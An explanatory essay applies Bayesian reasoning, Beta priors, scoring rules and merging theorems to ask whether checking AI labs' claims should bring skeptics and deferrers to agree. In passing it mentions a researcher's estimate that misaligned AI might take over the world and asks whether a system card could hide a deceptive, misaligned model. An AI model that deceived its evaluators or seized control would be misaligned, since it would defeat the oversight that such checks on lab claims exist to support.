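# Should a growing track record of AI lab claims settle disagreement over whether to trust the labs?

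## The disagreement and what a track record is supposed to do

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the AI labs), are also the main source of public information about those models. They publish test scores with each release, describe how their staff use AI, predict what their next systems will do, and promise to act in certain ways if those systems prove dangerous. Outsiders can check some of this, but usually late and only in part. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust what the labs say, and they disagree.

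In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no AL5 work.

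Two readers can draw different conclusions from that number. The deferrer, who starts with high trust in what labs publish about themselves, accepts the 26 percent as roughly right and concludes that AI has taken over a good deal of AI research in half a year. The skeptic, who starts with low trust, notices that Anthropic chose the measure and applied it to records the public cannot read. He also knows that the company had filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing, as Daily Sabah reported in June. He ends up believing roughly what he believed before.

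So far neither of them has expressed a view about AI. Suppose outside evaluators with full access to the same records had published the same 26 percent figure. If the skeptic would then update their beliefs as much as the deferrer did, the two disagree here only about how much to trust the source.

### Claims, records and reliability

A lab claim is a public statement by an AI developer about its own systems, plans or conduct. Some lab claims are results, such as a test score or the 26 percent figure, which anyone with the right access could check the day they appear. Others are forecasts, which can't be checked until their date arrives. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. A third kind is a promise about what the lab itself will do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives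 over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic, along with giving the 26 percent figure, restated its plan to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'.

Some claims don't fit neatly into one category. In June 2026, OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and training their successors with little human help) would arrive by March 2028, and Daily Sabah noted that the company also treats this as a goal. If it hasn't arrived by then, observers will have to decide whether OpenAI forecast badly or chose to go slower. Anthropic's proposal the same month for a worldwide suspension of frontier development raises a different problem. It was conditional on no competitor exploiting the pause to get ahead, so the commitment may never be tested.

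A claim is resolved when someone other than the lab has checked it and reached a verdict. A lab's track record is the list of its resolved claims and their verdicts. Its reliability is the probability that a claim of a given kind is true or, if it is a promise, that the lab keeps it. Reliability is defined separately for each kind of claim because a lab can report test scores scrupulously and still often break its promises. Forethought's *Design Sketches*, a set of proposals for tools to improve public reasoning, includes a "reliability tracking" tool that would similarly let users look up an actor's record on a particular topic.

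Some so-called track records don't fit the definition. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies. Every entry may be accurate, but a list of failures doesn't show how many promises the companies kept, so readers can't use it to estimate how reliable they are. Amodei (2026) errs in the other direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He concedes many mistakes, but the record he means is six years of his own company's conduct, as he himself assesses it.

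### How a claim can fail

The speaker may be lying, though this seems to be uncommon in benchmark reporting. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Lawrence Chan, who works on model evaluations, called outright fraud rare. Falsehoods that a company leaves uncorrected are harder to classify. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt described a pattern of uncorrected misconceptions that suit Anthropic's leadership, although parts of the leadership know better. That is his judgment as an outsider who talks to people there, and no public document settles it.

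The speaker may instead be honest but mistaken. Labs learn much of what they know about their own productivity by asking staff, who can misjudge it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A gap between a lab's result and an outside evaluator's also doesn't prove that either made a mistake. Epoch AI measured an average score of 55 percent over 16 runs of a Claude model on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Anthropic had claimed 65 percent. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings.

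A lab can also report correct numbers but claim more than they support. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step but compared it with models that had received no such prompt. Chan pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent under the same conditions as its rivals. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) treats such overreach as the central problem with capability claims. Companies test narrow tasks, then announce "reasoning" or "understanding". It recommends that policymakers ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. By that standard, "Claude leads 26 percent of R&D" is a fair statement about who does the work under supervision, but an overstatement if readers take it to mean that research now goes 26 percent faster,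 which the index does not measure.

A claim can be true even when the evidence given for it does not support it. Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, describes a Meta model that did lack dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests could not have ruled them out. The review also shows that labs can understate their models' abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

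What a failed claim predicts depends on whether it was a lie, an honest mistake or an overstatement. A lie should make readers suspicious wherever the lab has a motive to lie and little fear of exposure. An honest mistake reveals little about the lab's motives but a lot about which quantities are hard to measure. An overstatement doesn't make the detailed figures any less reliable, so the remedy is to read those figures as well as the headline. Simply counting failed claims loses this information.

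### Bayes' rule and the weight of an announcement

A reader's prior is the probability she gives to something before she sees the evidence in question. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise it, and the rule is simplest in odds (a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4):

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a lab announces that its new model can carry out a week-long research project unaided. Before the announcement, the skeptic and the deferrer both thought this 20 percent likely, and both think a lab with such a model would probably announce it. They disagree about how likely a lab without one would be to make the same announcement. The deferrer thinks internal review and the fear of embarrassment would nearly always prevent a false announcement. The skeptic thinks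 a false announcement is more likely than that, because people at the lab badly want the claim to be true and nobody outside can check it.

| | Deferrer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that the claim is true | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of the announcement if true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the announcement if false | 4.5% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 2 |
| New odds | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
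| New probability | 83% | 33% |

The figures are invented, but they show how two people with the same opinions about AI can read the same announcement, reason correctly, and end up fifty points apart. The difference comes entirely from the fourth line.

Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to trust the claim. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, raised this worry about a system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that a lab publishes with a model. He asked whether the card would look any different if the model were deceptive and misaligned. To the extent that he trusted Anthropic's judgment that the model was safe to release, it was partly because he had used the model himself.

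If the announcement in the table is typical of its kind, then 83 and 33 percent are also the two readers' estimates of the lab's reliability for such claims. Out of a hundred such claims, the deferrer expects about 83 to hold and the skeptic about 33. A track record can help here because outsiders can count how many held.

### The convergence argument

The hope that checking will end the disagreement rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full:

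1. For each kind of claim a lab has some reliability, which stays roughly constant while readers learn about it.
2. Outsiders resolve more and more claims. The cases are separate enough to carry fresh information, and they resemble the claims that nobody has checked.
3. Skeptic and deferrer accept the same verdict on each case.
4. Neither starts out certain: each gives some probability to the reliability that the lab really has.
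5. Both revise by Bayes' rule, and they learn about the lab from the verdicts, not from whether its unchecked claims sound right to them.
6. Both estimates therefore move toward the share of claims that held up, and the difference between them shrinks. This shrinking is convergence.
7. Readers who agree on a lab's reliability will give its next unchecked claim the same weight. Whatever they still disagree about is AI.

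The first five steps are assumptions, and the last two are meant to follow from them. The argument is neutral about whether to trust the labs, because a bad record would lower the deferrer's trust to the skeptic's level just as a good one would raise the skeptic's to the deferrer's. A skeptic whom no number of confirmed results could persuade has abandoned one of the assumptions, and so has a deferrer who finds an excuse for every failure.

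### Who trusts what

Few people who have published a view trust or distrust the labs completely. Epoch AI compared the labs' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own, using one model per developer, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Lawrence Chan reached a compatible view in a 2024 essay, arguing that headline claims often mislead but specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. His examples are models that were superseded long ago, so the essay is better evidence about the labs at that time than about the labs in 2026.

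Greenblatt believes "specific, precise, and non-speculative claims" in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms there prevent falsehoods. He puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, including the "90 percent of code" forecast, especially when Amodei has a motive to mislead. In the terms of the table, he thinks a false statement is much less likely to get out in a system card than in an offhand remark. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, had saved the same forecast expecting to laugh at it, but a year later its *Claim Chowder* (2026) found the forecast more facile than wrong.

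Harsher critics treat a model release, including its documentation, as advertising to customers and investors. Some of them object to the labs' warnings rather than their boasts. Daily Sabah collected several such views in June 2026. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the labs' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. The protest movement Stop AI, which wants much more caution than Sacks does, calls the labs' commitments empty words. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then pushed it. Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced,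 he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

Someone can distrust the labs and still think AI could become very powerful. Greenblatt doubts Amodei's numbers, but he also thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI systems will literally take over the world within ten years.

### Why forecasts of advanced AI depend on it

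Outsiders can answer many questions about AI without relying on the labs' word, because they can run the models and score them. They cannot measure as easily how much AI is speeding up AI development. Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much of this work AI does in practice. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, but the companies hold much of the data needed to fill the gap. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but this figure is also the company's own count.

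A forecaster who believes such figures has reason to expect research automation sooner. One who discounts them must rely on benchmarks and guesswork about how scores translate into research. The first may prepare for an acceleration that isn't happening, and the second may miss one that is. Forecasters who believe a figure must still work out what it implies. Greenblatt guessed in late 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. But two forecasters can only discuss what a number implies once they agree that it is real. Amodei wrote that by November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded outside evaluators. If they examine figures like the 26 percent and publish what they find, some of the most important lab claims could be resolved.

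## How checked claims change trust, with numbers

If the embedded evaluators publish and the 26 percent figure holds up, the skeptic should trust Anthropic's next internal figure somewhat more than he trusted this one. How much more depends on how one confirmed case weighs against whatever made him skeptical. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to treat his earlier opinion as a small track record too.

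### A prior as a stock of imagined cases

Give every resolved claim one of two verdicts, kept or broken, and let θ stand for the lab's reliability for claims of that kind. Neither reader knows θ, so each spreads belief over all the values it could have between 0 and 1. For repeated yes-or-no events, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note, the usual choice for this spread is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b:

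density at θ ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Raising a shifts belief toward 1, and raising b shifts it toward 0. Murphy (2006), in *Binomial and multinomial distributions*, interprets a and b as counts of virtual observations. A reader with a Beta(2, 8) prior reasons as though she had already seen two of the lab's claims hold up and eight fail. The mean, a/(a+b), is the probability she should give to the lab's next claim holding up. The strength of her prior is a+b, the total number of virtual observations.

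Updating is easy. If the lab's reliability is θ, the chance of a particular sequence of n claims with k kept is θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance, the exponents add, and the result is another Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The reader just adds the kept claims to a and the broken ones to b.

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this arithmetic for rating strangers who trade online. They start everyone at Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of θ equally likely. Seven good outcomes and one bad one then give Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8.

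A reader who uses no imagined cases does worse than one who does, even though imagined cases may look like a licence for prejudice. In Murphy's example, a coin lands tails three times in three tosses, and someone who goes by the observed share alone must conclude that it can never land heads. By the same reasoning, a reader who had seen a lab break three promises out of three would have to conclude that it never keeps one.

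### The skeptic and the deferrer

Suppose the skeptic's prior for the share of claims the lab keeps is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2, and the deferrer's is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. Both see the same cases and accept the same verdicts, and the lab keeps 80 percent of its claims.

| Shared cases | Kept | Skeptic's mean | Deferrer's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
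| 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 110 | 88 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The deferrer expected 80 percent and got it, so the skeptic does all the moving. With a bad record the roles reverse. If the lab keeps only 10 of 50 claims, the skeptic stays at 0.20 and the deferrer falls to 0.30. The gap is 0.10 again, because the number of kept claims cancels out of it:

(8+k)/(10+n) − (2+k)/(10+n) = 6/(10+n)

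The remaining disagreement between these two readers therefore depends only on how many cases they have both seen. The effect of each new case shrinks quickly. The first ten cases remove 30 points of disagreement, the next forty remove 20, and the sixty after that remove 5. After 50 cases the two estimates are still ten points apart, but each has a standard deviation of five or six points, so the gap is less than two standard deviations of either estimate.

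The Beta prior is only a convenience here, since general theorems give a similar result for many other priors. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates these theorems with two people watching the same coin.

### Stubborn priors

A more stubborn skeptic, at Beta(20, 80), also expects one claim in five to hold, but with more imagined cases behind that expectation. If 40 of 50 claims hold, his estimate rises only to 0.40, while the original skeptic's reaches 0.70. If the deferrer is equally stubborn, at Beta(80, 20), the gap between his estimate and the stubborn skeptic's after n shared cases is 60/(100+n), so they need 500 cases to come within 0.10 of each other.

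We can use this to check whether someone's response to a record is reasonable. Suppose a skeptic sees the lab keep 40 of 50 claims and moves from 0.20 to 0.25. In the Beta model, he would move that little only if his prior were worth 550 cases. He may have comparable evidence, perhaps from long experience of corporate announcements in other industries, but then he should be able to say what it is and why it applies to AI labs. A deferrer who drops only from 0.80 to 0.75 after the lab breaks 40 of 50 claims should likewise be able to justify a prior worth 550 cases.

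When two readers' priors differ in strength, kept claims can push the readers apart for a while. Suppose the stubborn skeptic starts at Beta(20, 80), the original deferrer starts at Beta(8, 2), and the lab keeps its first ten claims. The deferrer's trust rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the skeptic's rises from 0.20 to 0.27, so the gap grows from 0.60 to 0.63. If the lab keeps the next ten claims too, the gap returns to 0.60, and it shrinks with each kept claim after that. The effect is larger for a newcomer with no view, at Beta(1, 1), who starts 30 points above the stubborn skeptic and is 64 points above him after the first ten claims.

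Each reader's mean moves toward the observed share of kept claims, so the gap between two readers can widen only if the record is better or worse than both expected. If the record falls between their expectations, the gap must shrink. Two people who disagree more after a run of confirmed claims may therefore both be reasoning correctly, one from a weaker prior than the other.

### Two types of lab

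People often argue about labs in cruder terms than degrees of reliability, calling a lab basically honest or basically a marketing operation. To model this, suppose a lab belongs to one of two fixed types. A reliable lab keeps 80 percent of its claims and an unreliable one keeps 40 percent. A kept claim then doubles the odds that the lab is reliable (80/40), and a broken one cuts them to a third (20/60). The skeptic starts with odds of 1:9 that the lab is reliable, and the deferrer with 9:1.

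Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, the statistician I. J. Good called the last term the weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form because the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added. Here, a kept claim adds one bit. The skeptic starts at −3.17 bits and the deferrer at +3.17.

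| Kept claims in a row | Skeptic's odds | Skeptic's probability | Deferrer's odds | Deferrer's probability | Gap in probability | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% | 9:1 | 90% | 80 points | 6.34 |
| 3 | 8:9 | 47% | 72:1 | 98.6% | 52 points | 6.34 |
| 10 | 1,024:9 | 99.1% | 9,216:1 | 99.99% | 0.9 points | 6.34 |

The disagreement never shrinks when measured in bits, because both readers apply the same likelihood ratio to each case. The deferrer's odds are always 81 times the skeptic's. Their probabilities still converge, because near 100 percent even a large difference in odds makes only a small difference in probability.

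Whether the constant gap matters depends on what the readers are deciding. The difference between 99.1 and 99.99 percent hardly affects how much weight to give the lab's next benchmark score. But if trusting an unreliable lab would lead to disaster, the readers may care about the remaining doubt, which is about 1 in 115 for the skeptic and about 1 in 9,200 for the deferrer. The two could then reasonably pay for very different amounts of extra checking.

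Assuming ten kept claims in a row is also generous. If seven are kept and three broken, the evidence multiplies the odds by 128/27, or about 4.7. The deferrer's probability rises to 98 percent, but the skeptic's rises only to 35 percent. A very low prior takes even more evidence to overcome. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), an eye feature is ten times as common in people with Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, as in everyone else. Finding it in a patient raises the probability of the syndrome from 1 in 15,000 to only about 1 in 1,500.

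Both readers became more trusting after the seven-to-three record. Jern, Chang and Kemp prove in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* that when there are only two hypotheses, people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each cannot move in opposite directions. So if two readers using the two-type model see the same verdict and one becomes more trusting while the other becomes less so, they must disagree about what the verdict means as well as about the lab. The Beta model has a whole range of hypotheses, so a mixed record can move the readers toward each other. Five claims kept out of ten would move the original skeptic from 0.20 up to 0.35 and the deferrer from 0.80 down to 0.65.

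The Beta model also has this constant gap, though it is harder to see. For any two values of reliability, the ratio of the deferrer's relative odds to the skeptic's stays the same however many cases arrive. For 0.8 over 0.5, for example, the deferrer's odds start and remain 4,096 times the skeptic's. The two readers come to agree because the evidence concentrates both their beliefs in the same narrow range, where their initial difference hardly affects the mean.

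### Why a hit rate can mislead

Suppose a lab announces before each release that its new model will beat its previous one on most standard tests. Reliable and unreliable labs would both be right nearly every time, since a lab seldom releases a worse model as an upgrade. The likelihood ratio of a kept claim is then about 1, so fifty of them leave both readers of the two-type model where they began. In the Beta model, a skeptic who only counted kept claims would raise his estimate from 0.20 to 0.87. His count would be correct for claims of that kind, but he would be wrong to apply the 0.87 to harder ones.

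Now suppose the forecasts are so hard that a reliable lab gets 60 percent right and an unreliable lab 15 percent. A hit has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a miss has one of about 0.47 (40/85). If a lab gets only five of ten such forecasts right, the results still multiply the odds that it is reliable by nearly 24. That raises the skeptic's probability from 10 percent to 72, whereas the perfect record on safe claims left it unchanged.

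The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the coming year, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a full-hit rate of 48 percent. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of the forecasts concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition within twelve months. Forecasting that nothing unusual will happen, it says, "would score well and say nothing." This argument defends the report's own score, but it is sound. To judge a hit rate, a reader needs to know how often a less informed forecaster would have been right about the same events.

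### Scoring forecasts that come with probabilities

The comparison becomes much easier when the forecaster states a probability. A scoring rule turns each stated probability and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is

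q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

She can't change the second term on the right. The first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating her confidence worsens her expected score. The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and higher is better.

Suppose informed outsiders give each of ten events a 10 percent chance, and four of the events happen. The table compares the outsiders with a lab that gave each event a 40 percent chance and a lab that gave each a 90 percent chance.

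| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Total log score relative to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (outsiders) | 0.33 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.24 | +4.5 bits |
| 90% | 0.49 | −6.3 bits |

Six of the ten events never happened, but the lab that said 40 percent still scores better than the outsiders on either measure. The lab that said 90 percent scores worse than the outsiders, although it was right to expect more of the events to happen than they did. Counting hits can't distinguish the two labs, because both forecast the same events.

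A proper scoring rule rewards risky forecasts only when readers compare forecasters on the same questions. Suppose a lab gave a 99 percent probability to each of ten near-certain events, and all ten happened. Its Brier score would be 0.0001, which is almost perfect and far better than 0.24. But outsiders would have said 99 percent too, so the lab would have no advantage over them.

The log score also converts directly to a likelihood ratio. The 4.5 bits in the table correspond to a ratio of about 22 in favor of the lab's probabilities over the outsiders'. The log score's drawback is that a forecaster who calls something certain and is wrong scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Merdes and colleagues, who use the Brier score to grade simulated reasoners, mention a continuing debate over which score is more appropriate.

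Neither rule helps much with promises. A lab has a lot of control over whether it keeps a promise, and "we will do this, with 70 percent probability" is hardly a promise. Flat statements that something "will" happen are also hard to score. Read literally, they claim certainty, so a single miss brings an infinite penalty under the log score. If a reader substitutes a lower probability, she is scoring her own guess about what the lab meant.

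### What the arithmetic assumes

Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, works out what voters would need to reach agreement by updating. Among other things, they must interpret the same messages in the same way, and the quantity in question must stay constant. He concludes that "almost no interesting political predicaments satisfy all of these conditions." The calculations for lab claims rely on four similar assumptions, which are all already part of the convergence argument.

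1. The cases are independent. Jøsang and Ismail need this as well, and for them it rules out counting the same feedback twice. If fifty claims rest on only ten separate pieces of work, readers who count all fifty will come within 0.10 of each other on evidence that justifies only 0.30.

2. Readers agree on the verdicts. Put the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts through the Beta model as if a lab had made them. If both readers count full hits only, the skeptic ends at 0.44 and the deferrer at 0.52. If he counts full hits only and she gives half credit for partial ones, they end at 0.44 and 0.60, twice as far apart. More cases in the same proportions would never bring that gap below nine points.

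3. The lab stays the same. The updating rule ignores order, so a lab that kept its first forty claims and broke its last ten gets the same 0.70 and 0.80 as one whose ten failures were scattered. Most people would find the first lab more worrying. Jøsang and Ismail let old feedback count for less, on the ground that the party behind it may have changed.

4. The checked claims are typical of the unchecked ones. Bullock distinguishes convergence to agreement from convergence to the truth, and readers who learn from an unrepresentative sample can achieve the one without the other. Outsiders can rerun a test such as GPQA Diamond but cannot repeat Anthropic's count of the research that Claude leads. If labs are more careful with figures that others can check, the skeptic and the deferrer could both reach 0.80 on the checked claims and both be wrong to apply it to the rest.

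## When shared evidence must produce agreement

The skeptic and the deferrer in the last section moved closer together partly because both used Beta distributions and treated every case as independent. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agreement requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose two people watch the same events, update by Bayes' rule, and never rule out anything the other thinks possible. Each can then be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will converge, however far apart they started. The cases may depend on one another, and the lab may even change halfway through, as long as neither person ruled that out in advance.

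### The merging theorem

Write D(A) and S(A) for the probabilities that the deferrer and the skeptic give to an event A. An event can be anything about the lab's record, from "the lab keeps its next claim" to "in the long run it keeps more than half". Their total disagreement is the largest gap over all such events:

d(D, S) = sup |D(A) − S(A)|

D is absolutely continuous with respect to S if D(A) = 0 whenever S(A) = 0. In other words, the deferrer gives no probability to anything the skeptic has ruled out. Let Dₙ and Sₙ be their probabilities after they have seen the same first n cases. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state the theorem for evidence that keeps growing and eventually settles every event in question:

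if D is absolutely continuous with respect to S, then D gives probability 1 to d(Dₙ, Sₙ) → 0

If the condition also holds with D and S swapped, the skeptic is just as certain of it.

Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives a short proof. It uses a ratio, the probability the deferrer gave in advance to the record so far divided by the probability the skeptic gave it. From the skeptic's point of view this ratio is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present one. A martingale that can't go below zero must eventually settle, and absolute continuity makes the deferrer certain that this one settles at a finite number above zero. Each new stretch of record multiplies the ratio by the deferrer's updated probability for that stretch divided by the skeptic's. Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, these factors must be close to 1, so the two readers give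 nearly the same probability to whatever comes next.

For the two readers with Beta priors, the ratio approaches 4,096 if the lab keeps 80 percent of its claims. They come to agree on what to expect, but never on how surprising the past was.

### Time, and probability zero

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. In the earlier model with two types of lab, where a reliable lab keeps 80 percent of its claims and an unreliable one 40 percent, a reliable lab's record adds about 0.48 bits of evidence per claim on average. A skeptic who starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the lab is reliable needs about 41 claims to reach even odds, and one who starts at one in a billion needs about 62. So even an extreme skeptic can be persuaded quite fast if the cases are independent. But for a record of any given length, some prior is low enough that a skeptic who starts there would still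 doubt the lab.

No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. A skeptic who assigns zero probability to a lab being the reliable type will attribute even ten thousand kept claims to luck.

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what the other reader should expect in such a case. They split her probabilities into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to his, with weight δ, and a remainder that sits entirely on possibilities he has ruled out. She must then give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to polarizing, meaning that d rises to its maximum of 1. Suppose the deferrer gives the reliable type of lab a probability of 90 percent and the skeptic gives it zero. Then δ is 0.1, and she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they will polarize. He is certain they will merge, because he has no doubt that the lab will break most of its claims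 and that she will notice.

Readers can rule things out without being dogmatic. A reader who uses the two-type model is certain that the long-run share of kept claims is exactly 40 or exactly 80 percent. A Beta reader spreads belief smoothly and gives zero probability to any exact value. Each rules out what the other is sure of, though neither looks unreasonable. If the lab actually keeps 65 percent, the two-type reader becomes certain that the share is 80 percent and forecasts 80 percent forever. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, and that absolute continuity assumes a lot of agreement from the start.

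The theorem also concerns what the readers expect to happen, which may not be what happens. Nielsen traces this complaint to the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman, and asks when a Bayesian's probabilities must settle whether or not events match her expectations. He requires that the total evidence she has learned never become arbitrarily improbable under her prior. A growing track record does not meet this condition, because each uncertain verdict makes the exact sequence of verdicts less probable.

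### Agreeing on the forecast but not on the reason

Even if none of this gets in the way and both readers forecast the record equally well, they may still disagree about what they most wanted to know. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) gives the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The debate was about whether the weapons existed, and predicting how often news about them would appear would not have settled it.

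Suppose both readers have seen enough of a lab's checked claims to expect 80 percent of the next ones to hold. The deferrer thinks the lab is 90 percent likely to be candid, meaning that it takes the same care with figures nobody can check. The skeptic puts that probability at 10 percent and thinks the lab is probably careful only with claims outsiders can check. Since 80 percent of checked claims would hold for either kind of lab, each new result is equally likely under both explanations, and the readers stay at 90 and 10 percent however long the record grows.

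Their disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose 80 percent of a candid lab's uncheckable claims are true, but only 40 percent of the other lab's. The deferrer should give the next internal figure a 76 percent chance of being true, and the skeptic should give it 44 percent. Economists call this an identification problem, because no one can tell from the data which state of the world produced them. The disagreement is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers only events that the shared evidence eventually settles.

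### Readers unsure what a kept claim shows

That example was built so that the two explanations fit the checked record equally well. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that disagreement can last even when the fit is not exactly equal, if readers are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

Their basic example has two states, A and B, and two signals, a and b. For a lab, let A mean that it is candid and B that it says whatever suits it, and let a be a kept claim and b a broken one. In the standard version everyone knows that a candid lab keeps a share p of its claims, with p above one half, and that the other kind keeps 1 − p. After n claims, k of them kept, the odds that the lab is candid have been multiplied by

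(p/(1−p))^(2k−n)

If p is 0.75, each kept claim triples the odds that the lab is candid, and each broken one cuts them to a third. If the lab keeps more than half of its claims, the odds grow without limit, and both readers end up certain that it is candid.

Now suppose each reader is slightly unsure of p. The skeptic, who starts with a one-third probability that a lab is candid, expects a candid lab to keep 75 percent of its claims and an uncandid lab to keep 25 percent. The deferrer, who starts at two thirds, expects 77 and 23 percent. Each is 99 percent confident that the true shares lie within a band one point wide around those figures. The remaining 1 percent covers the possibility that the reader has misunderstood what kept claims show, in which case either kind of lab is equally likely to keep any share of its claims.

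With unlimited evidence both readers know the lab's long-run share exactly. All that matters then is how much probability density each had placed on that share under the two states:

final odds = prior odds × (density at that share if candid ÷ density at that share if not)

Inside a reader's band for a candid lab, the density is 0.01 + 0.99/0.01, or 99.01, if the lab is candid and 0.01 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9,901. Inside the band for a lab that isn't candid, the ratio is 1/9,901. Everywhere else the ratio is 1, and the reader goes back to the prior.

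| Long-run share kept | Skeptic: probability of candor | Deferrer: probability of candor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.98% | 67% | 33 points |
| 77% | 33% | 99.99% | 67 points |
| 80% | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| 25% | under 0.01% | 67% | 67 points |
| 23% | 33% | 0.02% | 33 points |

The readers never come within 33 points of each other, whatever the lab does. If it keeps 75 percent, the skeptic ends up more trusting than the deferrer, because the record matches the skeptic's account of candid labs and not the deferrer's. Before seeing any cases, each reader is 99 percent sure that they will learn the truth and 99 percent sure that the other won't.

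Making the doubt smaller doesn't help. If the 1 percent doubt and the width of the bands are both cut to one in a million, and the readers expect 75 and 75.0002 percent, the bands still don't overlap. The gaps are therefore almost the same as before, even though each reader is practically certain what a kept claim shows and the two nearly agree about it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that there are models with this kind of doubt arbitrarily close to every standard model.

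### Why the tails matter

The deferrer expected 77 percent, saw 75, and decided that kept claims revealed nothing about candor. The example depends on this reaction, which is odd because most people would make little of a two-point gap. To allow for that, Acemoglu and colleagues also considered doubts that fade smoothly with distance from the expected share. Whether agreement survives then depends on how fast the doubts fade, that is, on the tails of the distribution.

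Suppose two readers' expectations differ more. The skeptic expects candid labs to keep 65 percent of their claims and labs that aren't candid to keep 35 percent. The deferrer expects 85 and 15 percent. The lab turns out to keep 65 percent, which is 20 points below what the deferrer expected of a candid lab but 50 points above what she expected of the other kind.

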